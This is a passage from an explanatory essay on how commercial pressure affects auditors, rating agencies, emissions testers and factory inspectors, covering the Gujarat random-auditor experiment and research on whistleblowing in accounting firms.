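Nobody assigned the exams at random, so this is a natural experiment. People who qualified before 2010 may differ from those who qualified later in ways the comparison doesn't capture. The 2008 financial crisis, for instance, may have affected who entered the industry and what they learned in their first jobs. The researchers compared advisers in the same office and year and took account of experience, which rules out many other explanations but not all. They could count only the misconduct that came to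 light. Since both exams covered rules and ethics, the study shows the effect of more training rather than of having a code.

The advisers had to learn the rules to qualify, and they probably spent far longer on them than McNamara's developers spent on a summary of the ACM code. This may explain why the exam made a difference when a page of text did not. It can't explain why Pflugrath's accountants also made better judgements, since their contact with the code was brief. But their code came from an organisation and concerned a kind of decision they already knew how to make. The Ten Commandments had little to do with the puzzles, and Fatemi's tax accountants already knew that they should be honest.

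Training may help most when people have started work and can use what they learn, but have not yet settled into the habits of their office. This would reconcile the two positive results, in which the code helped accountants but not students, and the exam helped working beginners more than veterans. The explanation is partly a guess, because it rests on only two studies and no experiment has tested it directly.

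The result for advisers may not carry over to auditors. An adviser who cheats usually harms the client, and good conduct may even help the adviser keep the client. But if an auditor gives in over the coats, the client gets what it wanted and investors bear the loss. An exam that teaches people to treat clients fairly doesn't necessarily prepare them to refuse a client's request, which the client may also present as fair. The retailer's finance director, for example, would probably describe £38 million as a fair compromise.

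## What the records of audits, ratings and inspections show

Studies of the records of real audits, where firms can lose clients, conflict on whether financial auditors are more lenient when they have more to lose. Commercial interests have a clearer effect on credit rating agencies, garages that test vehicle emissions, and auditors of factory conditions. These occupations have weaker professional codes than financial auditors, or none, but they also differ from them in other ways.

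### Two signs of a lenient audit

Outsiders can't see an auditor give in, so researchers mostly use two indirect signs.

One possible sign of a lenient audit is an unusual accounting adjustment. Accountants record some gains and losses before or after any money changes hands, and these entries are called accruals. If a retailer writes down the value of its coats by £9 million, its profit falls but no cash leaves the company. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be, typically from its sales and equipment, and call the rest "discretionary". If the retailer has assets of £200 million and avoids the write-down, its discretionary accruals might be £9 million, or 4.5% of its assets. A large figure may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them, or that the company had an unusual year.

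The other sign is the absence of a going-concern warning, the auditor's statement that there is serious doubt about whether the company can stay in business. Managers dread these warnings because lenders and suppliers may withdraw credit. Researchers therefore check whether auditors of struggling companies warn less often when the client pays them more. But many struggling companies survive, so a missing warning isn't necessarily a mistake.

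These measures are still in use. *Does Size Still Matter?* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists the probability that an auditor issues anything other than a clean opinion among the ways to measure audit quality. None of these measures can distinguish an auditor who overlooked a problem from one who found it and kept quiet.

### Consulting fees

From 2001, American companies had to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used these disclosures to look for signs that companies had manipulated their profits. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services had larger discretionary accruals and more often reported small earnings surprises, meaning profits very close to what analysts had forecast. A company that narrowly meets a forecast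 may have done so by making a small adjustment to its profits. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs.

*The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that companies that disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse on the stock market on the day of disclosure than similar companies. The article describes this as only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for riskier audits. The finding is evidence about independence in appearance, since investors had no better view of the auditors' judgement than anyone else.

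DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked at going-concern warnings instead and found no significant link with non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link with non-audit fees among struggling manufacturers, though auditors who earned more from the audit itself gave more warnings. But in Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with larger non-audit fees gave fewer warnings. This suggests leniency, though the profession has long argued that auditors learn about a client from their other work for it, in which case some of the warnings they didn't give could have been false alarms.

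A restatement corrects figures a company has already published, so it is better evidence of a real error than an unusual accrual is. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the detailed fees of companies that restated their accounts with those of similar companies that did not, for 1995 to 2000. They found no significant evidence that companies restated more often if they had paid their auditor to design financial computer systems or do internal audit work, two services that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned auditors from selling to audit clients. Companies that paid their auditor more for unspecified services did restate more often, but those that bought more tax advice from their auditor restated less often. The retailer's £800,000 of tax advice might therefore help its auditor understand the accounts, even though it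 also gives the firm more fees to lose.

Some of these researchers had commercial ties of their own. Palmrose held a professorship named after the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and co-wrote an article attacking the SEC's rule on auditor independence as a regulatory failure. The restatement study's comparison of restating and similar companies is still sensible, and Palmrose's ties don't make the study wrong. But anyone who thinks fees can influence an auditor's judgement should take such ties seriously too.

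### Large clients

J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis tested in *Does Size Matter?* whether the offices of large audit firms favour their most important clients. They found that offices of the five largest firms of the time were stricter with clients that were larger relative to the office, allowing them less freedom over their accruals and being more likely to issue them going-concern warnings. Francis (2000), who held a professorship named after KPMG, told the SEC in a letter that auditors were "tougher" on their larger clients.

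Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the greater risk of lawsuits that comes with a large client. If the retailer collapsed after a clean opinion, its investors would have large losses and a good reason to sue. The result for accruals is less convincing than the one for warnings, because large companies often have steadier accounts whoever audits them. But both results count against the simple idea that an office becomes more lenient as a client becomes more important to it.

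### Shopping for an opinion

It is hard to tell whether companies get more favourable opinions by switching auditors just by comparing the opinions before and after the switch, because a company that dismisses its auditor may be in such trouble that the new one criticises it too.

Clive Lennox developed a method that deals with this problem by using past audits to estimate a company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and if it hires a new one. For the retailer, the estimates might be 60% and 35%. If companies in this position are especially likely to dismiss their auditor, they are probably shopping for an opinion, even if many of the new opinions are also unfavourable.

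Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied this method to American companies between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with managers waiting until they can guess the auditor's opinion. The figure comes from a statistical model because companies don't announce this motive. If it is roughly right, most companies that dismiss their auditors do so for other reasons, but an auditor's concern about losing a client over an unwelcome opinion is still realistic.

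*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used the same method on a long series of Spanish records. It found that companies could shop successfully for audit opinions by changing firms, but found no evidence that they could do so by changing partners within the same firm. An earlier study in China had found successful shopping among partners. The Spanish result is what one would expect if partners in the same firm hold each other to a common standard, as a professional code is supposed to make them do, but a firm's internal reviews could produce the same result without a code.

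### Why the audit studies disagree

A company that is growing quickly and buying its rivals needs more consulting than a stable one, and it will also have more unusual accruals for honest reasons. This could produce the link that Frankel and colleagues found between consulting and unusual accruals, even if no auditor had given in to commercial pressure. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can adjust only for those they can measure.

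Auditors also risk lawsuits and a damaged reputation. DeFond and colleagues think, much as DeAngelo did, that these risks outweigh what an auditor could gain by pleasing a client. But where the pressure from fees and the pressure from these risks roughly cancel out, a study of fees will show no effect even if both are strong. If lawsuits then became less likely, fees could start to sway auditors' decisions.

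Finally, the measures may miss rare leniency. Suppose auditors give in to one in twenty of the clients that buy a lot of consulting, and each concession is as large as the one over the coats, 4.5% of the client's assets. Average discretionary accruals across all these clients would rise by only about 0.2% of assets, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between companies. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises this possibility about the studies that found no link, and suggests that any harm might be limited to a small group of companies.

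The evidence makes it unlikely that auditors routinely give in to clients who buy other services, but it can't rule out occasional concessions, and a few of those can be very costly. It also can't show how much the code helps auditors resist, because auditors in each country worked under much the same code whether their consulting fees were large or small.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

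Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. A higher rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. The agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bonds, so differences between the bonds could not explain the results. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

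S&P's ratings rose in 1974 only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. If S&P had become more generous for a reason unrelated to payment, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too. The study is therefore better evidence about payment than most of the work on consulting fees, though it covers only one change at one agency.

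The study doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were more accurate, because investors have interests too. An investor who owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants who rated companies for an investor favoured that client's position, but less so when the company's investors were more sophisticated and so better able to scrutinise the rating. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

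### Adjustments to a rating model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts, such as mortgage-backed securities, that a bank divides into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first, so it can get the top rating, AAA, even if many of the debts are risky. The bank wants this slice to be as large as possible because investors accept less interest on it.

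A leading rating agency had a model that calculated how large a CDO's AAA slice could be, but the agency often allowed a larger one. In an invented example, the model might support £700 million of AAA debt in a £1 billion pool, and the agency might approve £760 million. Griffin and Tang found that the CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model received the largest adjustments, and that the likely legitimate reasons explained little of the adjustments.

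The agency later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. If the adjustments had reflected good expert judgement about things the model ignored, as an agency could argue, both groups should have held up about equally well. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing what the analysts were thinking, and they may well have believed in their adjustments. It is only indirect evidence about payment, though, because issuers normally paid for CDO ratings and Griffin and Tang had no comparable group of ratings that investors had paid for.

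### Emissions tests and nearby rivals

Competition can put pressure on an evaluator even when the price is fixed. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Garages make much of their money from repairs, and drivers who fail the test are 11% less likely to return the following year. A garage can therefore lose business by failing a car, just as an audit firm can by refusing a client.

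Across 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, the share of cars that passed rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each additional garage within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, garages passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

Cars in areas with many garages could be in better condition, so the researchers took account of each car's model, age, mileage and area. They also looked at garages that test only their owner's fleet and so have no customers to lose. These garages passed fewer cars, not more, when other garages were nearby. This suggests that fleets in areas with many garages differ from other fleets, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

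A change in the test gives better evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults before the test, for example by disconnecting the battery, but some of the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone drives it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, which made this method harder to use on the newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. If competition had only led garages to do better repairs, the newer cars' pass rate should have risen too.

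New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Owners of luxury cars, who are less likely to switch garages, got no detectable leniency. Both results fit the explanation that garages used leniency to win and keep customers.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on the garages. After these checks and complaints from customers, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The penalties may have prevented worse cheating, but they didn't remove the effect of competition. The harder test apparently did remove that effect for the newer cars.

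### Factory audits

Clothing brands and other buyers often hire outside auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. The auditors look for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and other violations of the buyer's code of conduct. That code applies to the factories, so it isn't a professional code for auditors.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes lasting differences between factories. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

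The study included who paid for the audit mainly as a control, to keep it from distorting the other results. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and people at the auditing company said this didn't depend on the factory's record, so it is less likely that better factories chose to pay for themselves. But buyers who make their suppliers pay may also care less about working conditions, and the study adjusted for the buyer's home country, not for each buyer. Some of the 8% could therefore reflect buyers' priorities rather than who paid.

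Auditors with more training recorded more violations, about 0.14 more for each extra course taken by the team's most highly trained member. At that rate, roughly four courses would offset the difference linked to payment. A postgraduate degree made no significant difference. The researchers treat the courses as a measure of professionalism, which could include a sense of duty to report violations. However, the courses taught skills such as interpreting labour law and detecting false payroll records, so they may simply have helped auditors find more violations.

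Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, even though the returning auditor presumably knew where to look. This fits the familiarity threat in the accountants' code, but a returning auditor with no loyalty to the factory might also miss new problems by concentrating on old ones.

In a follow-up study, Short and colleagues found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained, so the extra violations in longer lists were probably not all trivial. A longer list still isn't always more accurate, because an anxious auditor could write down every trivial fault.

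### Comparing the occupations

| Who judges | Commercial difference | What researchers found | Main restraints at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial auditors | More fees from other services | Conflicting results | Professional code, licences, lawsuits, reputation |
| S&P's bond analysts | Issuers pay instead of investors | Higher ratings where the conflict was greater | Reputation with investors |
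| Emissions testing garages | One more rival nearby | About 0.07 percentage points more passes | State licences and undercover checks |
| Factory auditors | The factory or its agent pays | 8% fewer violations | Training, and the reputation of the auditing company |

Lawsuits could account for much of the difference between auditors, who resist pressure better, and rating agencies and vehicle inspectors. Investors could already sue auditors for enormous losses, whereas American courts often protected credit ratings as expressions of opinion. A driver has no reason to sue a garage for passing a dirty car, and the people who breathe the fumes will never know which garage passed it. There is slight support for another explanation, that auditors have a stronger code. Most of the American audit studies used data from before the PCAOB existed, so its inspections can't explain why the effects of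 fees were hard to find.

The studies also differ in how well they could detect leniency. Bennett and colleagues had 28 million tests with two possible results, so they could detect an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point. No audit study could detect an effect nearly that small. Auditors could be as lenient as the garages without anyone being able to show it from accruals and going-concern warnings.

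To isolate the effect of a code, researchers would need to compare people who do the same work under the same laws, some with a code and some without. These records don't allow that comparison. The closest they come to separating the person from the workplace is earlier research on emissions inspectors that Bennett and colleagues cite. When inspectors changed jobs, their pass rates moved towards those of the new garage, although most earned an hourly wage and bribes were fairly rare. Any standards they had learned at the old garage apparently didn't last long.

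## A field experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported far more honestly when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this change in a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They picked at random which factories would use the new system, so differences between factories are unlikely to explain the results, although they might explain those of the studies of factory audits and consulting fees.

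### How plants bought their audits

In 1995, farmers sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An outside firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

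The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports. These rules resemble the parts of the accountants' code on competence and long association with a client.

But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that stayed under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

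Plants still had a reason to want a favourable report. When the board's own inspectors found serious violations at a plant, the board could have its electricity cut off. About one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment.

### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the two largest cities in Gujarat. In 2009 the researchers assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

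| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of them, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

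To set the bonus, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost.

In the decision rule for when an auditor gives in, random assignment cut the added chance of keeping the client to roughly nothing, because a plant could neither dismiss an honest auditor nor rehire a lenient one. The repeat measurements made detection more likely, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the board removed them. A plant could still offer a bribe, but it would have needed a larger one to make the risk worthwhile for the auditor.

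### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 112.5 and 150.

Honest readings could also cluster in the narrow band just below the limit. Cleaning smoke costs money, so plants might do just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. To test this, the researchers had the engineering colleges repeat the measurements at some of the plants under the old system near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors that measurements might be repeated. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in the narrow band, and 59% were over the limit, whereas only 7% of the auditors' readings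 were over it.

Part of the gap could have arisen even with honest auditors, because plants knew when the auditors were coming and some may have run their filters only that day. This doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why the colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured very clean smoke would have had little reason to report a dirtier figure. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings, and suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure.

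An audit partner may sincerely come to believe that the retailer's coats are worth £38 million, but it is hard to invent a measurement without realizing it.

Across all the air and water pollutants in this comparison, the colleges found that about 56% of readings met the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 84%. The auditors had therefore falsely reported compliance in roughly 29% of cases. That figure may not be exact for the old system as a whole, because the researchers chose many of the rechecked plants to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

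### Reports became more honest and the dirtiest plants cleaned up

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, from 29% of readings to about 5%. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to submit one. When the researchers adjusted for this by giving more weight to plants similar to the missing ones, the reduction was 19 points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, but the colleges found only 14% there.

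Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms. A stricter test, which compared each firm's readings with the colleges' repeat measurements, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

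Whatever ethical standards these firms had, they followed them more closely at some plants than at others. This resembles the earlier finding that vehicle inspectors' pass rates changed when they moved to a new garage, but the evidence here is stronger because plants were randomly assigned to the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation describes how widely readings vary, and using it as a common unit let the researchers average different pollutants. For example, one common measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average to about 148, still above the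 legal limit of 30.

As the example suggests, plants could cut their pollution a lot and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the board usually reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases with readings less than one and a half times the limit.

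The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than that of the fall in false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including the plants' earlier violations. J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

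The researchers also tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive because they depend on assumptions about the harm pollution does and omit some of the costs of reducing it.

### What the experiment can't show

The experiment tested all the measures together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But the bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence about its effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate.

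Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depended on the others. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, an auditor would still have profited from a reputation for leniency. And the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements, even with random assignment. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it.

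The experiment also did not test a code of ethics. The court's ban on false reports applied to both groups of plants, and it had clearly failed under the old system. A professional code might have failed too. Even if nearly all auditors had kept an agreement to refuse false reports, as Michael Davis's account of codes requires, they would also have had to agree not to work for less than the cost of an honest audit. The US Supreme Court rejected engineers' attempt to limit price competition, but a regulator can set the fee without that obstacle.

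A code might have more effect under the new system, where an honest auditor can follow it without losing business, or it might add little because the repeat measurements already make dishonesty risky. To find out, researchers would need to give a code to some of the auditors in each system.

The results may also not apply to work that depends more on judgement. The engineering colleges could check the auditor's reading by taking a sample from the same chimney, typically ten days later. But if one auditor accepts a value of £38 million for the retailer's coats and a second values them at £33 million, both may be honest. Later sales would help show which value was closer, but they also depend on the weather.

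Patterns across many audits could still reveal a problem that no single audit does. If an audit firm's clients with stock of doubtful value nearly always ended the year with a tiny profit, outsiders would have reason to suspect the firm's judgement. But companies can also reach a tiny profit by actually cutting costs, and investigators could not rule this out by measuring again.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for several years at a time, because an auditor's first year with a client is the most expensive. Another reason for caution is that the Korean study of financial audits found no support for taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

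### What happened after the experiment

The board's leaders approved the main changes in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which came in 2015. Software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, and plants paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required somebody to double-check the auditors' work.

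According to 3ie, the board had not introduced the repeat measurements by 2019, and its own officials were checking the reports instead. 3ie had an interest in showing that its study had been useful, so this admission is fairly credible. No official explained the delay, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have had too much influence. The state government did abolish 223 of the board's 728 posts in February 2018, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, part of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat.

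The board therefore adopted the cheaper measures but not the one that showed whether they worked. Random assignment lasted for some years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports that the board planned to use it again for the 2020–21 audits.

The Comptroller and Auditor General examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that some air readings didn't match those of the board's inspectors or of automatic monitors. Most of the reports also left out the total amount of pollution the plant released, and the public couldn't read any of them. The review concluded that these gaps had "defeated" the purpose of the audits. It did not compare the reports with ones from before 2015, so it doesn't show that random assignment failed. The mismatches could mean that auditors were inventing readings again or that pollution varied from day to day.

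Other Indian states showed interest. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017) announced a scheme in which the board would choose auditors at random and pay them with fees from the plants. Andhra Pradesh also consulted on such a scheme, but 3ie found that neither state had changed its system by 2019. Unlike Gujarat, neither had an existing supply of auditors or a court order requiring audits.

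In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules on environmental audits that combine random assignment of auditors with a code of conduct. The government is to write the code, which will cover integrity, ethics, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The rules already treat falsifying or concealing data as professional misconduct, and the government can permanently ban an auditor for it.

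The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create, although they forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the plants. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. The rules are also unclear about who chooses the auditor. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business responsible for the project) among an auditor's duties. If this lets businesses choose their auditors, and the guidelines let them pay the auditors directly, much of Gujarat's old system could return.

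## Who reports wrongdoing, and what a code adds

A regulator may never learn that an audit partner ignored evidence unless someone who saw it speaks up, whereas it can check a chimney's smoke by measuring it again. Accountants' codes call for them to speak up in some circumstances. Doing so often harms the person who speaks, and there is little direct evidence that a code makes people more willing to accept that harm.

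A junior auditor who thinks the partner knowingly accepted too high a value for the retailer's coats could object to the partner directly. If that fails, the junior could report the partner within the firm, for example through an ethics hotline, or outside it, to a regulator or a newspaper. An in-house AI evaluator has the same three options.

According to *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, the most common definition of whistleblowing covers current or former members of an organisation who disclose wrongdoing under their employer's control to somebody who may be able to act on it, whether inside or outside the organisation. Strictly, this excludes an audit firm that reports its client, since the firm isn't part of the client, but many researchers call that whistleblowing too. Telling a client's board about errors is an ordinary part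 of an auditor's job, while reporting a colleague isn't.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, left out those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

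Someone other than the company's board or management exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

The figure for auditors understates how much fraud they stop, because a study like this one leaves out cases where the auditor made the client correct its accounts before publication. But the auditors of the companies in the study had access to the books, and in about nine cases out of ten they missed the fraud, kept quiet about it or were slower to report it than somebody with less access.

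The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues connect this with SAS 99, an auditing standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 2002. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the standard requires audit teams to discuss how the client could commit fraud, question its managers, and change their tests if they find a risk. If SAS 99 caused the increase, a profession's written rules can make auditors expose more fraud by prescribing specific work rather than appealing to their honesty. But Arthur Andersen also collapsed in 2002 and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year, and either event could have frightened auditors into being stricter.

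### What whistleblowers lose

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with 14% to 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company but did not expose the fraud. The companies initiated nearly all of these changes of auditor. Dyck and colleagues found no significant compensating gain in new clients attracted by the auditor's reputation for honesty. Audit firms did win fewer new clients if more of their existing ones had turned out to be fraudulent, which supports DeAngelo's idea that an auditor's reputation acts as a bond. But exposing the fraud apparently didn't restore that reputation.

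These figures are large enough to matter in the earlier rule for when an auditor gives in. If silence raised a firm's chance of keeping the retailer as a client from 50% to 85%, and the firm valued that client at £2 million, silence would be worth £700,000, more than the expected loss of £500,000 from detection. The 50% is rough because it comes from only about 16 auditors.

Employees did worse. Over a third of those who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. Other researchers often repeat this figure, and Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite it as evidence of retaliation. But 82% here is about 14 of 17 people, and these people were making allegations, often in a legal dispute with the employer. In some cases it's unclear whether the company fired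 them for complaining or they complained because it had fired them. The study probably still understates the harm whistleblowers usually face, because people who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet.

### Paying people to report

Rewards seem to make a considerable difference to whether employees report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

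Dyck and colleagues considered other explanations for the difference. Health care is heavily regulated, and its companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The prospect of a reward did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere. But the comparison depends largely on one industry, which could be unusual in ways that nobody measured.

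Employees in other industries presumably had the same moral duty to report fraud, so many people who know about a fraud seem to stay silent for reasons that money can overcome. Such rewards would be harder to offer to auditors, because an auditor who stood to gain millions if the retailer's accounts were false would face a self-interest threat.

### What people say and what they do

Most research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do in an imaginary case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. Factors that look important in a questionnaire may therefore matter much less when someone's job is at stake.

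In some studies of hypothetical cases, people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say that they would report wrongdoing. Miceli, Dozier and Near studied actual decisions in a field experiment published in 1991 and found that people with higher scores were less likely to report it.

Many researchers go further and say that intentions don't predict behaviour. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that they have repeated this for decades with hardly any evidence. The meta-analysis doesn't prove the claim, because it compared the factors associated with intentions and with actions, and didn't follow the same people to see whether they did what they intended. But the link is doubtful enough that a questionnaire about reporting is better evidence of what auditors think they ought to do than of what they would do.

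### Reporting a colleague

In Curtis and Taylor's *Whistleblowing in public accounting* (2009), 122 auditors who supervised audit work rated how likely they would be to report three kinds of misconduct within their firm. They were significantly less willing to report if doing so would reveal their identity. Their willingness did not differ significantly between reporting anonymously and giving the firm a name it would protect. Auditors who trusted their firm to investigate and act were more willing to report.

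They were also more likely to report a breach of auditing standards than a breach of the professional code. That is a little discouraging if auditors are expected to enforce the code on one another, though the breaches in the hypothetical cases may not have been equally serious.

In *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, Taylor and Curtis (2007) examined auditors' loyalties by giving 120 senior auditors at one international firm three cases in which a supervisor broke the American code. In the first, the supervisor tells the auditor to sign off an unfinished test. In the second, the supervisor has a job offer from the client and takes over some of the audit work. In the third, the supervisor is driving a car from the stock of a dealer that the team is auditing, and discourages the auditor from doing some of the usual checks.

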